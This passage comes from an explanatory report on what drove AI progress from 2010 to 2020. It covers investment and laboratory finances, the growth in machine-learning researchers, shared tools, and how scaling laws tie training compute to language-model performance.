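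Medicine and facial recognition came next with $4.7 billion each, followed by video with $3.6 billion, and fraud detection and finance with a combined $3.1 billion. In 2020 drug discovery became the largest category at $13.8 billion, about a third of the year's total. Education technology received $4.1 billion, more than half of which went to Yuanfudao, a Chinese online tutoring company.

A tutoring app or a drug company can be a good AI business without extending what the best AI systems can do. Much of its money goes to teachers, laboratory tests, advertising and sales staff. Some spending on AI products still helped research indirectly. Self-driving companies, for example, hired machine learning researchers and bought graphics chips, and their orders gave chipmakers a reason to design better ones.

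Government money also went to both research and applications. Stanford HAI's 2019 AI Index reports that US civilian agencies expected to spend $973 million on AI in fiscal 2020. Half of that, $488 million, was for the National Science Foundation, which funds university research. The Defense Department's AI budget was secret. Bloomberg Government searched budget documents for AI-related terms and estimated it at $4 billion, much of it for building and fielding military systems.

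### What the leading laboratories received

DeepMind's finances are unusually visible, because British companies must file public accounts even when a foreign parent owns them. DeepMind earned nearly all its revenue from other companies within Alphabet, Google's parent, and Alphabet also financed its losses. Adding the loss to the revenue therefore gives a rough measure of what Alphabet spent on the laboratory each year:

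| Year | Revenue | Loss or profit | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | £54 million | £302 million loss | £356 million |
| 2018 | £103 million | £470 million loss | £573 million |
| 2019 | £266 million | £477 million loss | £743 million |
| 2020 | £826 million | £44 million profit | £782 million |

DeepMind made a profit in 2020, even though its costs rose again, because other Alphabet companies tripled what they paid for its services. In the 2019 accounts, Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. Staff were DeepMind's largest expense, at about £105 million in 2016 and £398 million in 2018.

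DeepMind's 2018 costs of £573 million were equivalent to about $765 million. This made it one of the most expensive AI laboratories in the world, but the total was only about 2 percent of what startups raised that year. These accounts exclude Google Brain, Google's other AI research group, whose budget Alphabet did not publish.

OpenAI had much less money than its launch suggested. When it started as a non-profit in December 2015, it announced that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and other backers had committed $1 billion, but said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. It later said it had raised about $130 million in donations in total, including less than $45 million from Musk. It spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, according to its tax return. OpenAI later said its leaders had concluded that year that they would eventually need billions of dollars a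 year, far more than they could expect from donors. In March 2019 they set up a company that could take investment, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion in it.

Nvidia's sales give a broader view of how much money went into computing. The company reports its data-centre revenue separately from its sales to gamers. Its fiscal years end in January, so fiscal 2017 is mostly calendar 2016:

| Fiscal year | Data-centre revenue |
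|---|---|
| 2015 | $317 million |
| 2016 | $339 million |
| 2017 | $830 million |
| 2018 | $1.93 billion |
| 2019 | $2.93 billion |
| 2020 | $2.98 billion |
| 2021 | $6.70 billion |

These figures are an imperfect measure of AI spending because they include chips for scientific supercomputers and exclude both Google's own TPUs and the consumer cards that many university researchers used. Part of the jump in fiscal 2021 came from Mellanox, which brought in about a tenth of Nvidia's total revenue that year.

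Nvidia's data-centre sales grew only 7 percent in fiscal 2016, more than three years after AlexNet, and then nearly sixfold in the next two years. If AlexNet's success set off a rush to buy data-centre chips, the rush began several years later. Even then, the leading research projects accounted for a small part of it. At about $10,000 each, the 10,000 graphics chips in the cluster that Microsoft built for OpenAI would have cost about $100 million, or about 3 percent of Nvidia's data-centre sales in fiscal 2020.

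### Which came first

Putting the results and the funding in order shows that neither always came first:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2012 | AlexNet wins the ImageNet contest after training on two consumer graphics cards |
| March 2013 | Google announces that it has bought DNNresearch, the company AlexNet's inventors had founded |
| December 2013 | DeepMind presents a program that learns to play Atari video games from the images on the screen |
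| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind for a reported £400 million |
| December 2015 | OpenAI's backers pledge $1 billion |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading Go players |
| October 2017 | DeepMind announces AlphaGo Zero |
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 |
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI |
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes its paper on GPT-3 |

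AlexNet, trained on about $1,000 worth of graphics cards, is the clearest case of a result that drew money. Its three inventors, Geoffrey Hinton, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, then founded a company called DNNresearch. In *Genius Makers* (2021), the journalist Cade Metz describes how Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid for the company in a December 2012 auction, which Google won with $44 million. DNNresearch had no products and no other staff, so the bidders could only have been paying for the three researchers and what they had shown they could do.

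Some money had come earlier. Public grants had supported Hinton's research for years, and the ImageNet researchers had paid online workers to label their photographs. DeepMind had raised venture capital since its founding in 2010. Google had started its Brain project in 2011, and in June 2012 its researchers reported training a very large network on frames from YouTube videos with 16,000 processor cores. One part of the network had learned to respond to cats. The next year, a group at Stanford trained a network of similar size on three machines with graphics chips. Google's greater spending had therefore given it little lasting advantage over researchers who knew how to use cheap graphics chips.

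Wider interest in AI came after AlexNet. Stanford HAI's 2019 AI Index shows that US web searches for "machine learning" took off in 2013, and its 2022 AI Index reports that private investment in AI more than doubled between 2013 and 2014. The timing is only weak evidence that the early results attracted investors, because the investment data begin in 2013 and don't show how fast investment was growing before AlexNet. Total US venture funding also grew roughly fourfold between 2010 and 2018, so part of the growth in AI funding would probably have happened without those results.

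The purchase prices are a poor guide to research budgets. The £400 million for DeepMind went to its shareholders rather than into chips. The sale mattered for research because DeepMind could then draw on Alphabet's money and hardware, and because it showed other investors that a laboratory with almost no revenue could be worth hundreds of millions.

By 2017, the investment was coming before the results. Training AlphaGo Zero took more computing than most organisations could have devoted to a board game, but Google already had the hardware. Its engineers had begun work on TPU chips in 2013, after calculating that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, speech recognition could double the computing its data centres needed. Google paid for the chips to support a consumer product, and DeepMind's researchers later benefited from them.

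GPT-3 also needed money that arrived beforehand. OpenAI could have paid the few million dollars for the final training run from donations. But donations could not easily have covered the staff, the earlier experiments and a cluster large enough to do the run in weeks. Microsoft's investment came ten months before the GPT-3 paper and included a cluster built for OpenAI's use.

### How results paid for bigger results

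Funding and results reinforced each other. When a laboratory produced an impressive system, a company or investor became convinced that a better one would be valuable and paid for more chips and staff. The laboratory used them to train a larger system, and if that system was also impressive, the next round of funding was bigger.

OpenAI went through this loop between 2019 and 2021. GPT-2 wrote passages coherent enough to attract wide press coverage, and Microsoft invested five months later. GPT-3 followed in 2020. That September, Microsoft bought an exclusive licence to its underlying technology, and in 2021 it invested again. Google's results also influenced Microsoft's first investment. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told the company's leaders in a June 2019 email that he was very worried about Google's lead in large-scale machine learning. The email later became public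 through a US antitrust case.

Disappointing results can also reduce investment, which then slows progress. In the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, AI systems fell short of what researchers had promised, and governments and companies cut their funding. In the 2010s, results came quickly enough to keep investors interested.

This loop is different from AI assistance, in which an AI system does work in place of a researcher or engineer. GPT-2 changed how much people were willing to spend on GPT-3, but people still designed the new model, wrote its training code and chose its data. Similarly, an aircraft manufacturer uses sales of one airliner to pay the engineers who design the next.

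Anyone measuring the effect of AI tools has to separate it from the effect of funding. If a laboratory with 100 researchers has a success, attracts investment and hires 100 more, it can do the work of 200 people. If the original 100 instead use AI tools that double what each of them can do, the laboratory does the same amount of work with the same payroll. The published results might be identical in both cases, so an observer has to look at staff and budgets to tell them apart. The funding loop also stops when investors can't or won't put in more money, whereas AI assistance could keep raising a laboratory's output after its budget stopped growing.

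### Was investment only a consequence?

A sceptic could accept this history and still argue that investment didn't drive progress, because researchers had the important ideas cheaply and investors arrived afterward to profit from them. AlexNet is the best example, but the transformer design behind GPT-3 also supports this argument. Its inventors at Google trained their largest version on eight graphics chips in three and a half days. Google paid their salaries, but many universities could have afforded the experiment itself.

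Large investments also often failed to produce what investors wanted. Self-driving companies received more startup money than any other kind of AI business in 2018 and 2019. Yet at the end of 2020, Waymo's service in part of the Phoenix area was still the only one in the US that offered driverless rides to the public. Language models, meanwhile, improved faster in 2019 than before, even though startup funding nearly stopped growing that year.

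These are good reasons not to use total AI investment as a measure of what drove research, but money may still have mattered to the research itself, because one result can attract investment that helps produce the next. Microsoft invested in OpenAI partly because of what language models could already do, and OpenAI then used Microsoft's hardware to train a better one. The flat startup funding of 2019 doesn't contradict this, since OpenAI's own funding rose sharply that year.

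Investment was probably not just a consequence of earlier results, because GPT-3 is unlikely to have appeared on roughly the same schedule without it. Even with cheaper chips, a group that still had AlexNet's budget in 2020 could have bought only about 1/66,000 of the compute that GPT-3 used. More efficient methods would have closed some of this gap, but nobody has shown how they could have closed all of it. Eight chips were enough to test the transformer's design, but too few to train GPT-3 in a reasonable time.

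However, because good results attract money, as the sceptic argues, it is harder to measure how much progress a given sum buys. Suppose one laboratory has unusually talented researchers. Its better results lead investors to give it more money, and its next results are better too. Someone comparing laboratories will find that the best-funded one does best, and may credit the money with progress that came from talent. Comparisons between years have the same problem, because funding and performance both rose throughout the decade and each pushed up the other.

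To tell whether resources drove progress or followed it, we can look at resources that grew for reasons unrelated to success in AI. The best example is the graphics chip, whose development gamers had largely paid for. Even in fiscal 2015, Nvidia earned about $2 billion from gaming, more than six times its data-centre revenue. Progress in neural networks cannot have caused the gaming market that made AlexNet's cards fast and cheap, but those cards let three researchers train a network that would have taken far longer on ordinary processors. In this case, at least, the resources came before the progress.

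## How many more people worked on machine learning?

AI investment also paid for people, who are harder to count than chips. Nobody keeps a register of machine learning researchers. When Sinick and a co-author tried to measure the field for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, they did not get far enough to estimate how fast the number of AI researchers was growing. Good data were still missing in 2026, when *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which models how research effort produces better algorithms, listed detailed staff figures from AI laboratories among the data that would improve its estimates.

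Indirect evidence from conferences, papers, doctorates and job profiles gives growth rates from about 1 to 66 percent a year. The most plausible figure is around 20 percent, which would make the field about six times larger over ten years. That is fast for a science. Across all fields, the number of researchers in OECD countries grew 3.3 percent a year from 1995 to 2005. But training compute grew far faster than the number of machine learning researchers.

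### The available counts

VentureBeat (2019) reported that NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, had 13,000 attendees in 2019, 40 percent more than the year before. Stanford HAI expected 13,500 in its 2019 AI Index and put attendance at more than eight times the 2012 level. In *AI conference attendance*, AI Impacts added up attendance at six of the largest AI conferences and found 27,396 attendees in 2018, 3.76 times as many as in 2011.

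The number of papers also grew quickly. Researchers post many of their papers on arXiv, a free website, before or instead of publishing them formally. Stanford HAI counted 5,478 AI papers there in 2015 and 34,736 in 2020. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found 1,206 papers at five leading conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. Growth was slower in computer vision, where *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (2021) reports that the top conferences published about 12 percent more papers each year.

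Other estimates count individual people. In its 2019 report on AI talent, the Montreal company Element AI counted 22,400 people who had written a paper for one of 21 leading conferences in 2018, up 36 percent from 2015, according to VentureBeat's *Global AI talent pool is growing but there's still a shortage* (2019). Element AI (2019) also searched public profiles and found 36,524 self-described specialists, up from 22,064 a year earlier. Stanford HAI reports that US universities awarded 77 percent more computer science doctorates in AI and machine learning in 2019 than in 2010.

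| Measure | Period | Change | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New US doctorates in AI and machine learning | 2010–2019 | 1.8× | 7% |
| Authors at 21 conferences | 2015–2018 | 1.4× | 11% |
| Papers at top computer vision conferences | 2010s | – | 12% |
| Attendance at six large conferences | 2011–2018 | 3.8× | 21% |
| Papers at five leading conferences | 2014–2024 | 10× | 26% |
| NeurIPS attendance | 2012–2019 | 8× | 35% |
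| AI papers on arXiv | 2015–2020 | 6.3× | 45% |
| Self-described AI specialists | 2018–2019 | 1.7× | 66% |

Some of this growth would have happened without the decade's breakthroughs. In Sinick's data, AI publications grew by about 50 percent every five years from 1995 to 2010, or 8 percent a year. *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science* (2019) found that the number of people publishing annually across computer science grew 10.6 percent a year over roughly two decades to 2012.

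### What the counts miss

By the end of the decade, the size of the hall limited attendance at NeurIPS. In 2018, 9,000 tickets sold out in 12 minutes, and the next year the organisers held a lottery. Submissions have no such limit, and AIhub's *NeurIPS continues to grow in size and diversity initiatives* (2019) reports 6,614 in 2019, about 1,800 (37 percent) more than in 2018. Attendance rose by a similar percentage, so the ticket limit probably did not distort that year's growth much. A bigger problem with using NeurIPS to measure the field's growth is that it specialises in the kind of AI that became fashionable, so its growth can include researchers who switched from other branches of AI.

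Attendance figures for 2020 are not comparable with earlier ones because the pandemic moved most conferences online. Total attendance at nine major conferences almost doubled that year. Attendance at IROS, a robotics conference, rose from 2,678 in 2017 to 25,719 in 2020, when it let people watch the talks for up to three months. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2026) covers 2010 to 2025 but combines online and in-person attendance, so a growth rate for the 2010s should stop at 2019.

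Counts of "AI talent" depend heavily on who qualifies. Element AI's first report found about 22,000 people, shortly after the Chinese company Tencent had estimated 200,000 to 300,000, according to IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* Element AI also ran a stricter search for people who listed specific software tools, to exclude those who used AI as a buzzword. BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report finds Canada has third-largest concentration* reports that this search found 6,138 people. In 2020 Element AI widened its search to more kinds of job and found 477,956 people, only 1 percent of whom worked in research (BetaKit, 2020).

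The 66 percent rise in self-described specialists is therefore a poor measure of growth in research. It added more than 14,000 people in about a year, while US universities were awarding only a few hundred AI doctorates annually. Many of the newcomers had probably changed their job titles or moved from related work.

Relabelling also affects the doctorate figures. University departments report each graduate's specialty in a yearly survey, and in 2016 the survey's organisers clarified that AI includes machine learning, which may explain some of the later increase. Published shares also differ. The Computing Research Association's *The AI Index* (2021) states that AI-related doctorates rose from 14.2 percent of US computer science doctorates in 2010 to around 23 percent in 2019. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) uses the same survey but gives 10.2 percent for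 2010 and 14.9 percent for 2020.

Doctorate counts also measure how many people join the field each year, not how many work in it. If 150 researchers join a field and 50 leave every year, it grows by 100 people a year even though the number joining stays the same. US counts exclude people who trained abroad, moved in from physics or statistics without a doctorate in the field, or never took a doctorate.

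*Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) finds that nearly all the growth in computer science papers from 2010 to 2025 came from an increase in the number of authors, rather than from each author writing more. It divides credit for each paper equally among its co-authors. This suggests that paper counts are a reasonable guide to headcount, but arXiv still exaggerates the growth because an established researcher who starts posting papers there looks like a new one.

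In one series, from Stanford HAI, the total number of AI conference papers grew only 9 percent from 2010 to 2019, or about 1 percent a year. The leading conferences grew much faster over a similar period, so part of their growth may have come from researchers who had previously published at lesser ones.

Many of the people in these counts were students. At AAAI, a large general AI conference, more than 68 percent of submissions in 2019 had a student as first author. Students do much of the field's hands-on research, but a new student usually gets less done than an experienced researcher. In a field that grows 20 percent a year, about half the members have joined within the last four years, even if nobody leaves. Headcount therefore probably grew faster than experience.

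Most of the counts leave out engineers who don't publish, although training a model like GPT-3 needed a team of them. *The U.S. AI Industry's Demand for AI-Skilled Researchers Is Increasing* (Page and Heston, 2020) looked at Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft. From 2013 to 2019 these companies published AI papers at a roughly constant rate, while their job advertisements for researchers with machine learning skills rose more than sevenfold, or about 38 percent a year. The companies may have kept more research secret, or each paper may have taken more work. Advertisements, like doctorates, measure hiring rather than total staff, but the number of such researchers at the five companies also rose 27 percent in the year to June 2020. Paper counts therefore probably understate how fast industrial research grew.

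### Researchers moved to where the chips were

In 2010, 44.4 percent of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry and 42.1 percent went into academia. By 2019, 65.7 percent went into industry and 23.7 percent into academia. The number entering academia stayed roughly level, so companies took most of the additional graduates.

Some professors also left academia, fully or partly. Gofman and Jin (2021) found 211 such departures by AI professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, 149 for industry jobs and 62 to found startups. The yearly number rose from none in 2004 to 15 in 2012, according to *2019 AI report tracks profound growth* (Klein, 2019), and reached 42 in 2018 before falling to 33 in 2019. These numbers are small for a field with thousands of researchers, but the professors who left included some who had trained many others, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who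 went to Google, and Yann LeCun, who went to Facebook.

Gofman and Jin write that companies attracted professors by offering computing resources and large datasets as well as high pay. More computing lets a machine learning researcher test more ideas, because testing one usually means training a network. Training AlexNet took five to six days on two graphics cards. A researcher with only those two cards could do about five training runs of that size in a month, while one with 200 cards could do about 500. A researcher who gains that much computing adds to the field's research capacity without adding to its headcount.

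Large technology companies' share of papers rose at all ten major conferences that Stanford HAI examined, reaching 29 percent at NeurIPS in 2019. The researchers who compiled those figures call the unequal access to hardware a "compute divide". University researchers could partly get around it by working with companies. In computer vision, the share of top conference papers with authors from both academia and industry rose from 15 to 37 percent over the decade.

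Professors who left universities also stopped teaching. Gofman and Jin found that students at the affected universities later created fewer AI startups and raised less early funding. They did not measure the effect on research, but losing experienced supervisors could plausibly have slowed the training of new researchers.

### Shared code, open papers and online courses

People could also get more done in 2020 than in 2010 because others had published tools. The most important were software libraries, collections of ready-made code for building and training neural networks.

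Software libraries began doing the calculus that training requires. For example, the toy network that learns to double a number has one parameter, set to 1.5, so an input of 4 gives 6 instead of 8. If the error is the square of the difference, it equals 4, and its slope with respect to the parameter is 2 × (6 − 8) × 4 = −16. The negative slope means that raising the parameter reduces the error. If training subtracts 0.00625 times the slope from the parameter, the parameter rises by 0.1 to 1.6.

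A real network has millions of parameters in many layers, and each parameter needs its own slope. Before good libraries existed, a researcher with a new design often had to work out the formulas for these slopes by hand and write code to calculate them quickly on a graphics chip. Krizhevsky wrote his own graphics-chip code for AlexNet. A library such as Theano, from the University of Montreal, keeps track of the operations in a network and works out the slopes automatically, so trying a different design might mean changing only a few lines of code.

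Torch, an older library, also gave researchers ready-made network layers. Google released TensorFlow in 2015, and Facebook released PyTorch, a successor to Torch, about a year later. By 2020, users of the code-sharing site GitHub had bookmarked TensorFlow about 153,000 times, PyTorch 46,000 times and Theano 9,000 times, according to Stanford HAI. Bookmarks measure interest rather than use, but they suggest how widely people shared the same few tools.

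None of this was AI assistance, because a library applies fixed rules of calculus that people programmed into it. Some laboratories tried tools that automated design choices, but people using a library still decided what to build.

Publishing papers openly also saved time. The ResNet paper, which described the winner of the 2015 ImageNet contest, appeared online that December, six months before it was presented at a conference. Other groups could start building on the method at once, often with published code, instead of spending months rediscovering it.

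Online courses mainly increased the number of people who could work on machine learning. In 2011, about 100,000 people signed up for a free Stanford course on the subject. According to Element AI (2020), online courses and easier tools helped AI talent grow in countries such as Brazil and India.

Nobody has measured how much these tools raised output per person. *Behind the Paper Explosion* found almost no growth in papers per author, but the tools may still have helped. Researchers may have used the time they saved to run larger experiments, and reviewers may have come to expect more from each paper.

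### A reasonable range for research labour

The number of people doing machine learning research probably grew by 10 to 30 percent a year between 2010 and 2020, or roughly 3- to 14-fold over the decade. Growth below 10 percent is unlikely, because computer science as a whole was already growing about that fast and AI's share of it was rising. Some measures grew by more than 30 percent a year, but mostly for other reasons, such as researchers switching to NeurIPS or starting to post on arXiv. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories may still have grown faster than 30 percent a year. DeepMind's staff costs nearly quadrupled between 2016 and 2018, although some of the increase came from higher pay.

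Labour grew more slowly than money and very much more slowly than compute:

| Input | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| People doing machine learning research | 1.1- to 1.3-fold |
| AI startup funding, 2010 to 2020 | about 1.4-fold |
| Training compute of notable models, 2010 to 2020 | 3.2-fold |
| Hardware spending on the largest runs, AlexNet to GPT-3 | about 4-fold |
| Training compute of the largest runs, AlexNet to GPT-3 | 5.7-fold |

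It is less certain that the number of researchers grew more slowly than startup funding, because the highest estimate of labour growth is close to the growth in funding and both series include relabelled work. The number of researchers clearly grew more slowly than compute. Even if it had grown as fast as arXiv papers, at 45 percent a year, it would have risen about 41-fold in ten years, while the training compute of notable models rose about 110,000-fold. The extra researchers' contribution is much harder to measure. For computer vision, *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort led to between 0.8 and 2.4 doublings of efficiency.

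## How did more compute make AI systems more capable?

Training compute grew far faster than the number of researchers. Developers can use extra compute to improve a model by making it larger, training it on more data or for more passes over the same data, or giving it simulated experience, such as games it plays against itself. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers found that using more compute in these ways lowered error by predictable amounts for images, speech and text, but that each further improvement of the same size required many times more compute than the last.

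### Larger models, more data and more practice

A larger model can learn more complicated rules. The toy network with one parameter can learn to double a number, but it can't learn to double even numbers and triple odd ones, however many examples it sees. More data makes a network less likely to learn the wrong pattern. A network that has seen only five photographs of a rare bird, all on branches, may learn to recognise the branch instead of the bird. Extra passes over the same data also help, because each round of training changes the parameters only slightly, but a model that sees the same examples too often starts to memorise them.

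Doubling either the size of a language model or the amount of text it learns from doubles its training compute. Our World in Data reports that since 2010 the number of parameters in AI models has doubled about every year, and the amount of training data every nine to ten months. Together, those rates would double compute about every five months, close to the growth researchers have measured.

In a game, compute can also produce the training data. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and after 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. This works for Go because a computer can apply the rules exactly and tell who won. Photographs and prose follow no such rules, so the data for vision and language had to come from people.

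### ImageNet and the case for more data

Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues began building ImageNet in 2007, when most computer vision researchers were working on better algorithms rather than bigger datasets. They took their categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by meaning, and searched the web for pictures of each. Many of the results were wrong, so the team paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, to mark whether each picture showed the object. Several people judged each picture, and the team collected more votes for categories that people find hard, such as Burmese cats.

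Earlier collections of labelled photographs typically held tens of thousands of images. AlexNet, with its 60 million parameters, would probably have memorised a collection that small, so its success in 2012 depended on the labelling as well as on the graphics cards.

*Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) argued that researchers had been neglecting data. Graphics chips had become more powerful and models larger every year since AlexNet, but the largest standard training set was still ImageNet, with about a million images. To test the effect of more data, the team used a private Google collection of 300 million images in 18,291 categories. An algorithm had labelled the images using signals from the web, and about 20 percent of the labels were wrong.

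They trained a 101-layer network on these images, then trained it further on smaller, hand-labelled datasets for particular tasks. On ImageNet, the share of images the network labelled correctly with one guess rose from 77.5 to 79.2 percent. On a test of finding and outlining objects in photographs, its score rose from 34.3 to 36.7 out of 100, and to 37.4 after training on both collections.

Sun and colleagues also trained on random samples of 10, 30 and 100 million images. Each time the number of images roughly tripled, the score rose by a similar amount. More passes through the full collection also helped, raising the object-finding score from 35.0 after 1.3 passes to 36.1 after 2.6 and 36.8 after 4. Larger networks gained more from the extra images, with a 152-layer network improving by 3 points and a 50-layer one by only 1.9.

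These gains are modest for 250 times as many images as the ImageNet contest provided. The researchers thought the gains understated the value of data, because four passes through the images took two months on 50 graphics chips and left no time to find the best training settings. The experiment also does not separate the effect of data from that of compute, because every sample got four passes, so training on 30 times as many images took 30 times as many operations.

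A lack of data probably held back computer vision before 2012, but more data cannot explain the later gains in the ImageNet contest, because the training images stayed essentially the same. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) argues that human annotations were still indispensable, even though networks could do much of their learning from automatically labelled images.

Language models needed no labellers, because the next word in a text is already the right answer, but they still depended on human judgement. To train GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to. It kept only links with at least three net upvotes, so the voters had unknowingly helped choose text worth learning from. A later version of the collection held 20.3 million documents, or about 23 billion tokens.

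### Error falls in a regular way

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu tested whether the effect of data follows the same pattern in different fields (*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, 2017). They divided large datasets into samples, each about twice the size of the last, and searched for the model size that worked best on each. The experiments took about 50 years of graphics chip time, spread over many chips.

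In every field, error followed a power law:

error = a × (amount of data)^−b

The exponent b determines how quickly error falls. If b is 0.3, ten times the data multiplies the error by 10^−0.3, or about 0.5. The table shows what the measured exponents imply:

| Task | Exponent b | Fall in error with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising images, one guess | 0.309 | 51% |
| Recognising speech | 0.299 | 50% |
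| Translating German into English | 0.128 | 26% |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 19% |
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 14% |

The last two rows are not strictly comparable with the others because they measure a model's average "loss", a score for the quality of its predictions, rather than its share of wrong answers.

Better network designs lowered the error at every amount of data but did not change the exponent. Two quite different designs for predicting words had exponents within about 1 percent of each other. Researchers with a better design therefore started with a lower error, but they still had to multiply their data by just as much for each further improvement.

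The law held only when there was enough data and the model was large enough. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the image networks did no better than guessing. Models that were too small stopped improving as data was added. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters levelled off at about 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million at about 860 hours. Developers therefore had to enlarge the model along with the data, which made progress more expensive. For word prediction, training on ten times the data required a model about five times as large, so each pass through the data took about 50 times as much compute. Enlarging both reduced loss by 14 percent.

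### The scaling laws for language models

By 2019, several studies had found power laws relating performance to the amount of training data, but *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) noted that nobody could yet predict how much a larger model would help. In January 2020, a team at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues), which gave formulas for model size, data and compute together. The team trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of the Reddit-linked text.

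Researchers measured loss, which depends on the probability a model gives to the token that comes next. If it gives that token a probability of one in two, the loss is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. If it gives one in ten, the loss is 2.30. The reported figure is an average over many tokens, so a lower loss means the model generally gives higher probabilities to the tokens that come next in real text.

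The exponents were 0.076 for the number of parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. The formula for compute assumes that developers divide it well between model size and data:

loss = (3.1 × 10^8 ÷ compute in petaflop/s-days)^0.050

The formula gives a loss of 2.66 for one petaflop/s-day of compute. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, an 11 percent fall. The last column below converts each loss into the number of equally likely tokens that would make guessing just as hard.

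| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Predicted loss | Equally likely choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 6.6 |

Steady progress required exponential growth in compute. Adding 10 petaflop/s-days to a training run of 10 petaflop/s-days cuts the loss by 3.4 percent, but adding the same amount to a run of 100 cuts it by only 0.5 percent. Even a 660,000-fold increase in compute, the increase from AlexNet to GPT-3, would cut a language model's loss by only about half.

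The proportions of the network mattered much less than its size. Kaplan and colleagues found that making a model of a given size much deeper and narrower, or shallower and wider, changed the loss by only a few percent. The type of network did matter. An older design, the LSTM, matched the transformer on the early tokens of a passage but did worse on later ones, where a model has to use more of the preceding text.

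No theory explained these formulas, and they could not hold forever, because even a perfect model cannot always guess the next word. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that two of their formulas would conflict at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, where the formula for compute would start to predict a lower loss than the formula for data allowed. They suggested that the loss at that point, about 1.7, might be close to the lowest any model could reach, but warned that the compute figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. A few months later, GPT-3 used 3,600 petaflop/s-days, which was within that range. Brown and colleagues found that the trend had continued for another hundredfold increase in compute with only small deviations.

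### A correction in 2022

The 2020 formulas also implied that developers with ten times as much compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that "big models may be more important than big data". Several laboratories then built ever larger models but trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3.

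This advice turned out to be wrong. At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that developers should increase model size and data at the same rate. They fitted a formula with three parts:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, the second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little training text. Once the model is large, adding parameters barely reduces the second term, so it is better to use compute to train on more text.

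Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 percent, compared with 60.0 for Gopher and 43.9 for GPT-3.

The disagreement came partly from how the OpenAI researchers ran their experiments. Developers usually make smaller adjustments towards the end of training, so that the parameters settle. Kaplan and colleagues planned these adjustments for one fixed length of training, then used losses from partway through to estimate how shorter runs would perform. A model in the middle of a long run does worse than one whose run was planned to end there, which distorted the comparison between model size and data. Many of their models also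 had fewer than 100 million parameters, too small to show a slight bend in the trend.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the study, found that the three-part formula's fitted values were inaccurate and its margins of error implausibly narrow. The corrected formula still supported increasing model size and data in equal proportion. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two. At Chinchilla's ratio, OpenAI should have used GPT-3's compute to train a model with about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

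The correction suggests that data matters more for language models than the 2020 paper had indicated. It is also evidence that progress did not come from bigger training runs alone, because Chinchilla did better than Gopher with the same amount of compute.

### Why a small fall in loss can bring a new ability

Chinchilla's loss on a standard collection of Wikipedia articles was only about 4 percent lower than Gopher's, but it did better in 51 of the 57 exam subjects. Hoffmann and colleagues caution that Chinchilla may have seen more of the Wikipedia test text during training than Gopher had, so even the 4 percent figure could overstate the improvement.

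A small fall in a language model's loss can accompany a large gain in ability, partly because loss is an average over all tokens, and most of them are easy or unimportant. Suppose one token in 100 is the answer to a sum. If a model goes from giving the right answer a 1 percent chance to giving it 90 percent, its loss on those tokens falls from 4.6 to 0.1. The average over all tokens falls by only 0.045, or about 2 percent of a typical loss, even though the model has learned to add.

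The way people score a task can also make progress look sudden. If an answer takes ten steps and a model gets each step right 80 percent of the time, it gets the final answer right 11 percent of the time. If its accuracy per step rises to 95 percent, it gets the final answer right 60 percent of the time. A test that scores only the final answer would show a jump even if a test of each step showed steady improvement.

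GPT-3's arithmetic improved sharply with model size. The version with 13 billion parameters solved two-digit additions about half the time and almost never solved longer ones, while the full model solved 80 percent of three-digit additions. *How Small Can 6G Reason?* (2026) summarises later experiments in which models trained with less than about 10^22 FLOP scored close to chance on several tasks, but performance rose sharply at around 10^23. Our World in Data also describes such leaps as abrupt, but notes that some researchers attribute them to the choice of test.

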